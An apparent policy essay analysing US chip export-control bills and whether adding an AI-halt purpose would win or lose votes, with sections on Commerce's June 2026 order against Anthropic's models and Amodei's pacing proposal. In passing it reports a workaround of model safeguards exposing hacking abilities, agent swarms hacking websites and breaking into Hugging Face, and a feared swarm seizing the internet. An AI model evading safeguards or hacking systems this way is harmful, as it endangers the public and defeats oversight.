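As a concession, the amendment would forbid sales of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, instead of the two years set in an earlier version. A temporary ban suits a policy of staying a generation or two ahead. Supporters of a halt would need longer-lasting powers, or they would have to win the same argument again every 18 months.

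The amendment also depends on disputes unrelated to chips. In mid-July, Democrats voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of the Iran war and the bill's cost. Four months later, Mollenkamp still described the amendment as "proposed". The amendment includes three bills, but not the Remote Access Security Act, which has the largest recorded vote behind it.

By then the Huang scandal had drawn in party leaders. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called on Congress to pass all three bills. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he favored limiting China's access to the technology and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, jointly urged Congress to pass bills like the AI OVERWATCH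 Act as part of the defense bill. In their statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), they cited national security as their reason and did not mention the pace of American development.

### The White House's objections

White House officials privately urged members of Congress to reject the GAIN AI Act in the autumn of 2025, before Huang made his own case to Trump. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that chip controls served an AI-doom agenda. In his view, people who feared AI itself wanted governments to control computing power and used China as their argument.

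Sacks continued his attacks in January 2026 by endorsing a social media post that blamed the AI OVERWATCH Act on Trump's opponents and former Democratic officials. Shortly afterward, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill anyway, with support from both parties.

Sacks had a point about some of the bills' supporters, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for AI safety rules. But he was wrong about the lead sponsors, who want to speed up American AI. Republicans could disregard the accusation because nothing in the bill's text supported it.

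Banks also opposed the White House staff while claiming to support the president. He presented the AI OVERWATCH Act as a bill to "reinforce President Trump's policy", because it would write into law Trump's existing ban on selling the best chips to China. Republicans who voted for it could tell voters they were protecting Trump's own rule. They could hardly say that if making a halt possible were also a stated purpose of the bill, since Trump has no such policy.

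The administration had taken no public position on the 2026 bills by mid-July. Chalfant reported in late August that the administration and the technology industry opposed all three. In November the administration declined to comment on them.

After the December 3 hearing, White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton told Mollman and Feldman that the administration had been "very consistent" and that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies." He did not endorse or reject any bill, but he gave the administration's reason for restricting exports, that American developers should have the chips. Under a halt, the government would stop some of those developers from using the chips to train larger models.

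Chris MacKenzie, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Reuters in November that the White House was the bills' remaining hurdle. He thought the scandal had made it "costly" for the administration to side with Nvidia against Congress. A halt purpose would make it easier to side with Nvidia, because the White House could say it was defending American AI developers against a plan to stop them, and the bill's text would support that claim.

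The White House has nevertheless restricted American AI when it saw a foreign threat. According to American Action Forum, it justified its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic by citing a reported way around the models' safeguards and what foreign users might do with the models' hacking abilities. An administration that wants to win the AI race can therefore accept strong government power over an American company if it has a security reason.

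Trump could still sign chip limits he dislikes. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes Darrell West, a technology scholar at the Brookings Institution, who expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending and money for the Iran war. It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI. Steinhauser puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass as high as 65 percent, and he expects both sides to make concessions.

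That estimate is for bills about China, and it comes from an advocate. Trump wanted a defense bill in 2025 too, and he never had to decide whether to veto the GAIN AI Act because negotiators had already removed it from the bill. The White House's best chance to stop a provision is before the text is final. If negotiators have to give something up to reach a deal, a halt purpose would be easy to drop, since the sponsors do not want it either.

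### Scott and Warren at the December hearing

The Senate Banking Committee called its December 3 hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage* and invited Huang as the only witness. The two senators who opened it agreed that China should not get advanced American chips but disagreed about almost all other AI policy.

Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records Scott's certainty that someone would win the race "to control machine intelligence". He said that "losing this race is not an option", and neither was "sitting this race out". A country that halted its own frontier training while China continued would be doing what Scott ruled out. A halt that both countries agreed to would be different, but his insistence on a winner leaves little room for that either.

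Warren spoke next and took nearly the opposite view. "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," she said, adding that the public had called for aggressive action and that she would fight for it in the coming Congress. But whatever people thought of AI regulation, she said, she had not met one American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

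Both senators then asked for tighter chip controls. According to Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (2026), Warren told the committee that Huang had lobbied successfully against the chip provisions in the previous year's defense bill, and that she and her colleagues were working to pass such bills this year. Scott told Huang that the defense bill should include the export-control bills of Republicans Banks, Ricketts and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that this was the first time Scott had signaled support for the package.

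Scott probably changed his mind because of the scandal, since he spent his opening statement on smuggling, remote access and who at Nvidia knew what. That is evidence that a security argument can still win over an important senator, but not that a safety argument would have persuaded him.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". People who disagree about basic principles can often agree on a particular decision, or on a modest reason for it, if nobody makes them settle the principles first. Scott and Warren agree on a modest reason, that China's military should not have the best American chips. Scott also wants those chips to help America win, and Warren wants the government to restrain the companies that use them. They can vote for the same bill because it doesn't address how fast American companies should develop AI.

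A declared halt purpose would make these legislators take a position on a halt. Scott can now defend a yes vote to any constituent as a vote against the Chinese military. With a halt purpose in the text, he would also have to explain why he voted to help stop a race he called impossible to sit out. He could not dismiss the added words as symbolic, because a later administration might cite them to restrict AI training in Texas.

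Warren would gain much less from adding a halt purpose than Scott would lose. She already supports the chip bills and has said she will pursue limits on AI in the next Congress. She kept the two subjects separate at the hearing, and so got a bipartisan demand for chip controls without giving up on regulating AI. She may have separated them only because she thought the distinction was obvious, but a sponsor who needed Republican votes would have good reason to do the same.

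The agreement might be stronger than this suggests. Legislators often vote for large bills with provisions they dislike, and a hawk who badly wanted to keep Nvidia's best chips from China might tolerate a vague sentence about being prepared to slow AI. A clause giving BIS new duties toward American developers would be harder for him to accept. Nobody has offered these senators either text, so how many would withdraw their support is a guess.

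### How a popular addition can lose a vote

The number of people who like a halt purpose is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip bill aimed only at China has 62 votes in the Senate and needs 60 to advance. Its sponsor then adds a halt purpose. Twenty senators welcome the change, but 15 of them were already going to vote for the bill, so it gains only five votes. Eight supporters who want to win the AI race withdraw, which leaves the bill with 59 votes, one too few to advance.

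| Senators | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Supporters of the China-only bill | 62 |
| Supporters who leave over the halt purpose | −8 |
| Opponents who join because of it | +5 |
| Supporters who now like the bill more | 0 |
| New total | 59 |

The sponsor could truthfully say that 20 senators liked the change and only eight disliked it, and the bill would still fail by one vote. Fifteen of those 20 were already voting yes. They may now speak more warmly about the bill or work harder for it, which can help, but each still has only one vote, and the bill needs one more convert from the other side to pass.

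The result depends on how much support the bill had to begin with. If it had started with 75 votes, the same gains and losses would leave it with 72. The Remote Access Security Act had a similarly wide margin in the House, where more than 170 of its 369 supporters could have switched sides and it would still have had a majority. The Senate has not held a separate vote on any of these chip bills, so nobody knows how wide their margin is there.

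A halt purpose would probably win over few of the chip bills' opponents. It would gain a vote only from a senator who would reject controls on China but accept them as a step toward stopping AI. Many of the Democrats who want to restrain AI companies already support the bills, as Warren does. Opponents are more likely to share the view of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia. The Straits Times reports that the council argues the measures could undermine American competitiveness. A senator who thinks a ban on sales to China is bad for American companies will object even more to a halt.

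A presidential veto would raise the number of votes needed. If all 100 senators voted, an override would take 67 of them and two thirds of the House, so the hypothetical bill would fail with either 59 or 62 Senate votes. Its sponsor would therefore have to keep Trump from vetoing it, and adding a purpose that his administration rejects could do more damage than losing eight senators.

Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires, including the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House with 369 votes. The new Democratic majorities could reintroduce the chip bills, and Warren would be well placed to lead the Banking Committee. Democrats would almost certainly still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump would still have to sign the bills. If Warren then combined the chip controls with the AI limits she has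 promised to fight for, she would be asking Banks, Ricketts and Scott to vote for both in a single bill.

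## Who a safety purpose could bring in

Warren kept chip controls and limits on AI separate at the December 3 hearing, but three days later another Democrat, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, combined them. In an interview with TIME, Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced AI models, on new data centers and on sales of powerful chips to China, arguing that national security required it, according to Popli's *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (2026).

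Her plan is a concrete version of the argument that a safety purpose would widen support for chip controls. The first premise is that the public wants the government to restrain AI. The second is that some of the politicians who speak for this public care little about beating China, so the security framing gives them no reason to fight for chip controls. The third is that the controls can serve both camps, since a government can use licenses to hold back either China or AI. If these premises hold, a halt purpose would bring in people whom the security framing does not persuade, and they might outnumber the hawks who left.

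### What each proposal would do with chips

Slotkin's chip measure is an ordinary security control, because it would stop sales to one country. It would be stricter than the current policy, which reviews H200 sales to China case by case. She has opposed those sales before. When Trump decided to allow them, she and seven other Democratic senators called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure", according to her office's *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization*. The new parts of her plan are the pauses on models and data centers.

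She also wants a joint House and Senate committee on AI that could write laws and oversee the industry (Slotkin, 2026). Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. That committee is a poor precedent for a halt, because its leaders pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads by 1967. A hawk might like the model because Congress kept tight control of the technology while the country built as much of it as it could.

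Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has gone much further in tying exports to a halt. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed new laws. Those laws would have to, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and let communities reject data centers. The bill would also order the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for large-scale training or use of AI, to any country without comparable laws.

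According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the export ban is meant to stop a global race toward mass unemployment or "an AI that destroys the planet". The ban is therefore a real example of a chip control with a halt purpose. Unlike the security bills, it does not single out China. Few countries, if any, have all the laws it demands, so on a plain reading it would end sales of AI hardware to Germany, Japan and Britain. China might come closer than those countries to meeting one condition, because it already requires security assessments for many chatbots before launch. But China would probably fail other conditions, such as the one on union jobs.

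The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, would speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies, according to FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group that endorsed it. Supporters of the two bills could agree to keep chips from China, but OVERWATCH's supporters want to sell more chips to Germany, while the other side would sell none until Germany changed its laws.

Sanders's second bill is closer to a bare statement of purpose. He and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also make it US policy to use international agreements, allied coordination and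 "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world".

That line doesn't specify a chip, country or threshold, so officials would have to decide which exports it covered. The summary's definition of superintelligence would give them a lot of room, since it includes systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". But the bill has one advantage over a chip control with a halt purpose added, which is that it would ban the activity at home directly, so export law would only have to deal with foreigners.

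The bill's supporters include an OpenAI employee who works on safety and a Google DeepMind engineer, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The engineer, speaking personally, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Both endorsed a ban, which the much larger staff statement in July had avoided. Cappelletti still thinks the bill is unlikely to pass.

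A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, has a better claim to bipartisan support. It would create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, but it would not control chip exports. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, citing swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites.

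In January 2025 Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which aims to cut American AI ties with China. He therefore holds both views that a broader coalition would need to combine, but he has put them in separate bills.

Advocacy groups have also been careful about which arguments they use. Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI safety rules, but it backed the GAIN AI Act on grounds of growth and security. Gizmodo reported that its president, Brad Carson, called advanced chips the "jet engine" of the American AI industry. Carson could easily have made a safety argument if he had thought it would win more votes.

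The Alliance for Secure AI wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping to end what its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, calls reckless competition. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He told Marketplace that some of the chip bills might well pass, but did not present them as a way to halt anything.

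### What the polls measure

The public supports AI safety measures, but most of that support is for something milder than a halt. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Newsweek does not give the poll's date, sample size, or exact question wording.

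The word "guardrails" is so vague that people who want chatbots to stop giving children dangerous advice and people who want to ban frontier training can both support them. When nine in ten people do, many of them must have voted for politicians who oppose a pause.

Older polls came closer to asking about a slowdown. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on technological competition with China. Eighty percent chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent chose developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults. Sixty-four percent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

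These two results support the broadening argument more than the Quinnipiac figure does, because their questions mentioned a drawback or a prohibition. But they predate the AI incidents of 2026, and neither question was about chips. People who accept slower development in return for rules may change their minds when they hear that China would keep going. Support for a pause is therefore probably sensitive to wording in a way that support for guardrails is not.

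Nobody appears to have published the survey needed to answer this question, which would present the same chip control with different justifications. A pollster could describe one bill to three random groups, telling the first that it keeps chips from China's military, the second that it would help the government pause AI, and the third both. If about 60 percent support the bill, each group would need roughly 1,500 people for the pollster to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. The pollster would also have to break down the results by party, because a gain among Democrats in safe seats would not replace the Republican votes a bill needs in the Senate.

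### What the midterms changed

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January. Newsweek quotes Sanders telling CNN afterward that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". That seems right. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Chip export licensing doesn't address any of these concerns, and it might add to the one about electricity bills by leaving more chips in the country for new data centers.

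*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while the pro-safety ones did well. This should make legislators less afraid of the industry's money, which matters for a halt purpose because chipmakers and cloud companies would probably spend heavily against it. But Democrats did well overall, so a group that backed many winning Democrats would look successful whether or not its ads persuaded anyone.

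The elections are even weaker evidence about chip controls. Huang resigned from Nvidia more than a week after the vote, and the scandal advanced the chip bills far more than the campaign did. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* links the new Republican interest to anger at Nvidia. The bills had no safety purpose when those Republicans joined.

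The stronger effect may be on who sets the agenda. A new majority chooses committee chairs and decides which bills get floor time, and Slotkin and Sanders are both on the side that will have that power. In 2027 they could get a hearing for a chip bill with a halt purpose, which would have been very difficult in 2026, though a hearing would not win the Republican votes the bill needs.

### Votes or only enthusiasm

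The politicians most likely to welcome a halt purpose mostly support chip controls already. The table gives a judgment for five of them.

| Senator | Record on chips | Likely effect of a halt purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin (D) | Opposed H200 sales to China | More enthusiasm, same vote |
| Warren (D) | Co-leads the AI OVERWATCH Act | More enthusiasm, same vote |
| Hawley (R) | Introduced his own bill to cut AI ties with China | Same vote, if he still preferred separate bills |
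| Sanders (I) | Would ban AI hardware exports to most countries | Perhaps a new vote, but not on a defense bill |
| Coons (D) | Opposed H200 sales to China and wants to win the AI race | A vote at risk |

Sanders is the best candidate for a new vote, but he would be hard to win. The chip bills are most likely to pass inside the annual defense bill, which he regularly votes against over its military spending. A halt purpose in one amendment would probably not change his vote. It could win him over only if leaders brought a chip bill to the floor by itself.

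A safety purpose could add few votes in the House. Only 22 members voted against the Remote Access Security Act in January, and some others did not vote. The group whose first priority is a halt is also still small. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the data center moratorium in June, she had nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

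A halt purpose could lose Democrats as well as Republicans. In November 2025, Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, joined Tom Cotton to introduce a resolution on American dominance in AI. Coons said that the country's prosperity and safety depended on "our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America’s artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). The security framing already works for Democrats like him. When Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in April, its Senate sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats.

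John Fetterman of Pennsylvania opposed the data center moratorium, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China." PBS reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected it. When New York paused data center construction in July, he made the same complaint, warning that "China wins" (Bennett 2026, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*). Both measures were direct halts to building in the United States, so he might tolerate a vaguer statement of purpose in a chip bill. But his reaction shows that a sponsor cannot assume a halt purpose would gain more Democratic support than it lost.

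Enthusiastic supporters can still help when a bill has the votes but leaders ignore it. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by a huge margin, then stalled in the Senate for most of a year. Campaigners who phone senators every week, or donors who make a bill their priority, might get it floor time. A halt purpose would give AI safety groups a much better reason to do that work than the possibility of a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

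But those groups can also campaign for the bill as it stands, and Americans for Responsible Innovation already does. A sponsor who can have their help without the halt purpose has little reason to give up hawks' votes by adding it. The argument that a halt purpose would broaden support would be stronger if these groups threatened to withhold their support unless the bill mentioned safety, but none of them seems to have done so.

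### Controls as fuel for rivalry

Some people who fear advanced AI put more hope in an agreement with China than in restrictions on it. Sanders unveiled the superintelligence bill while Xi was visiting Washington, and that day he urged Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Maria Cantwell of Washington State and 16 colleagues made a similar request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

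Other Democrats used the same visit to press Trump on export controls, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes. Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference that day. The party was asking Trump to make a deal with Xi without conceding anything on chips.

Seeking a deal is compatible with supporting chip controls. The United States negotiated arms treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting its access to Western technology. None of the politicians who want a deal appears to have rejected chip controls as a provocation, and both of Sanders's bills call for export controls. So far, then, there is little evidence that a safety coalition would split over rivalry.

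Differences between supporters could become more serious in actual negotiations. China would probably ask for relief from chip controls as part of any agreement to limit training. People who support the controls in order to stop superintelligence might accept that trade if inspectors could verify the limits. Those who want to keep China behind would see it as giving up the main American advantage in exchange for a promise. Beijing is also likely to doubt the safety purpose. When Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in September and asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay, Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

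Sanders's approach of applying one rule to every country might look more sincere to Beijing. It would also lose him the support of the hawks, who want a rule aimed at China, and of the allied governments that would no longer have access to American hardware.

### The first decision to halt

Both camps can support chip controls because the controls lengthen the American lead, and the camps don't have to agree on what the lead is for. Amodei has most clearly stated the safety purpose, which is to use the lead to proceed more cautiously. In a post that Newsweek quotes, he wants chip controls and better lab security to slow China "enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies."

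Hawks want to keep the U.S. lead in AI. Brian Mast, the lead House sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, told an audience in June that chip controls would let the United States stay ahead in the race and extend its lead. An article republished by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) reports that Mast and another congressman called the race "indefinite". If they are right, there is never a good time to give up part of the lead.

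Suppose the controls keep China 12 months behind. A safety advocate proposes a nine-month pause to work on keeping the next models under control, and points out that the United States would still be three months ahead afterward. The hawk objects that nobody can measure the lead that precisely. If the lead is really six months, the same pause would leave China three months ahead. Both are reasoning sensibly from the same facts, and they would have to settle a disagreement they could ignore when they voted for the controls.

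New evidence of danger might not unite safety advocates and hawks. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as central to the debate over the future of American technology controls. If signs of it appeared, safety advocates would want to stop before people lost the ability to understand the results. Hawks would think this the worst possible time to stop, because the first country to achieve it might gain a lead that no rival could close. The two groups would therefore disagree most when a halt was most likely to be considered.

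The coalition might not have to last that long. A law can stay in force after its supporters stop working together, and a president who wanted a halt could use powers that hawks had voted for with China in mind. The halt purpose would help that president defend this in court. But hawks can foresee this, so they have reason to reject the purpose at the start or to insist on limits that would make it useless.

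Some controls also need regular renewal. BIS depends on Congress for its budget every year, and the Senate's proposed chip ban would expire after 18 months. If a halt began before then, its supporters might have to ask the hawks who opposed the halt to renew the ban while American developers were still halted.

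## What happened in 2026 when export controls met calls to slow AI

Two events in 2026 partly tested these predictions, though neither added a halt purpose to a chip control. In June the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models on national security grounds. The order showed that the government can force a company to withdraw models without stating a halt purpose. In September, while Congress was considering the chip bills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he called for both slower AI development and an end to chip sales to China.

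### The June order

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of the most capable American models. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company of a new license requirement. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

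This letter was much broader, covering everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not block only these people at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | The White House issues an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies over new frontier models |
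| June 12 | Lutnick sends the letter, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| June 23 | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Lutnick exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5 |
| About June 30 | The shutdown ends |

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) counts 18 days of shutdown, while *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) counts 20.

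The order began when another American company complained to senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to press reports cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The workaround could reportedly give users access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

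### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal provisions. One lets Commerce require a license when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for using a rule about a few countries to restrict every foreigner.

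Even if Commerce had named only China, a second legal problem would remain, because using Fable 5 may not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines this problem. A lawyer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives answers to her questions, but not the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Export rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has long classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

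Commerce could answer that customers can extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument because BIS does not apply the same reasoning to ordinary software. An engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, but showing that program to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export.

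Congress has also behaved as if BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown points out that the Remote Access Security Act would grant that power, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it.

The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The models became available again about a week after it filed suit. The government therefore used a doubtful legal theory to obtain a worldwide shutdown of more than two weeks before a court was likely to examine it. A longer halt would give judges time to rule on that theory.

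### What a security label could and could not do

The June order needed almost none of the support that a chip bill needs. One cabinet secretary signed a letter, and the models were off within a day. The Commerce Department did not have to persuade senators, chipmakers or allied governments, or say that it wanted AI development to slow down.

The order did not stop any training, however. Anthropic could keep building its next model while customers waited for the current ones. The order came closest to restricting development when it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign researcher direct access to a model's weights probably is a release of technology. Export law can therefore restrict some of an AI company's work inside the United States, though not the training run itself. If Commerce had kept foreign researchers away from the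 weights for a year, it might have slowed the company considerably, but Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 after two weeks.

Adding a halt purpose to the 2018 Act would have helped Commerce with only part of its legal trouble. It would have weakened the objection that a worldwide ban had little to do with Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but lawyers could still argue that answering a question is not an export. Congress would have to change what the law covers to resolve that second objection, and it could do so for security reasons alone.

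The security label also left the government's motives unclear. Just Security reports speculation that officials singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons, so this was hard to rule out. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead put such models in a temporary category on its public control list, so every developer would know which abilities worried the government. That would make a future order look less arbitrary, and it would not require a halt purpose either.

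On June 26 another developer, which Parekh identifies as OpenAI, said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a "short-term step". Its cooperation suggests that a leading AI company will accept a delay when officials give a security reason and the delay looks brief, but it is weak evidence that a company would accept a longer one.

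For allied governments, the order was a bad precedent. British and Dutch users lost access on the same terms as Chinese users, and the organizations that Anthropic said could use Mythos 5 from June 26 were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. This would have given European ministers who already worried about depending on American technology more reason to worry. But the episode lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a diplomatic dispute like the one over the MATCH Act.

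Two bills in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would replace this improvised use of export law with explicit powers over models, but neither would add those powers to chip controls.

In July, weeks after Commerce had used export law to switch off an American company's best products, senior senators still put three chip bills into their proposed amendment to the defense bill. Legislators who wanted to win the AI race were evidently still willing to give BIS more power over chips. It probably helped that Commerce had presented its action as a security measure. If Lutnick had written that Fable 5 was too dangerous for anyone to use, those legislators would have had to decide whether they agreed.

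### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei's company, Anthropic, supported chip controls long before he asked anyone to slow down. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI. Anthropic later argued, in a paper on what the rivalry with China might look like in 2028, that the democracies' main task was to avoid squandering their lead in computing power.

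Amodei was already defending chip controls on safety as well as security grounds. In an Axios interview relayed by Finviz, he said that cutting off China's supply of chips would give the United States "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. In June 2026 he listed chip controls with transparency laws among the policies that "preserve optionality", or keep choices open. But he did not yet want to use the time to slow down. In an earlier essay he had called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable because authoritarian countries would continue.

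Over the summer, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved models could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

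Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check the companies' safety work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. The last step would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

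He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so the response to his essay is evidence about a milder purpose than a halt. A backlash would suggest that proposing a halt would provoke a worse one, but a calm response would not show that a halt was safe to propose.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out the argument that democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any more. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. So he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad. These controls would lengthen the democracies' lead, and a slowdown would then use up some of it.

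### How controls buy time

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Progress is measured in months of work at full pace, and the leader starts nine months ahead. If the leader drops to half pace and the rival continues at full pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 18 months. If export controls cut the rival to 0.8 of full pace, the gap shrinks by 0.3 months every month, and the lead lasts 30 months.

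For safety, the important number is the delay, or how much later the leader reaches a given capability than it would have at full pace. In the first case, the leader makes nine months of progress in 18 months, a delay of nine months. In the second, it makes 15 months of progress in 30 months, a delay of 15 months, so the controls allow six more months of safety work.

| Leader's pace | Lead lasts, rival at full pace | Delay | Lead lasts, rival at 0.8 | Delay |
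|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 months | 9 months | 90 months | 27 months |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 9 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 9 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 0 (a full halt) | 9 months | 9 months | 11 months | 11 months |

When the rival runs at full pace, the delay is always nine months, however the leader uses it, and this is Amodei's limit. Export controls raise the limit, but far more for a mild slowdown than for a halt. A leader that stops completely gains only about two extra months from the controls, because a rival moving at 0.8 of full pace still catches up in less than a year. The argument that controls give the leader more time is therefore a good one for pacing but a poor one for a halt by the United States alone. If a halt bound both countries, controls would instead help enforce it.

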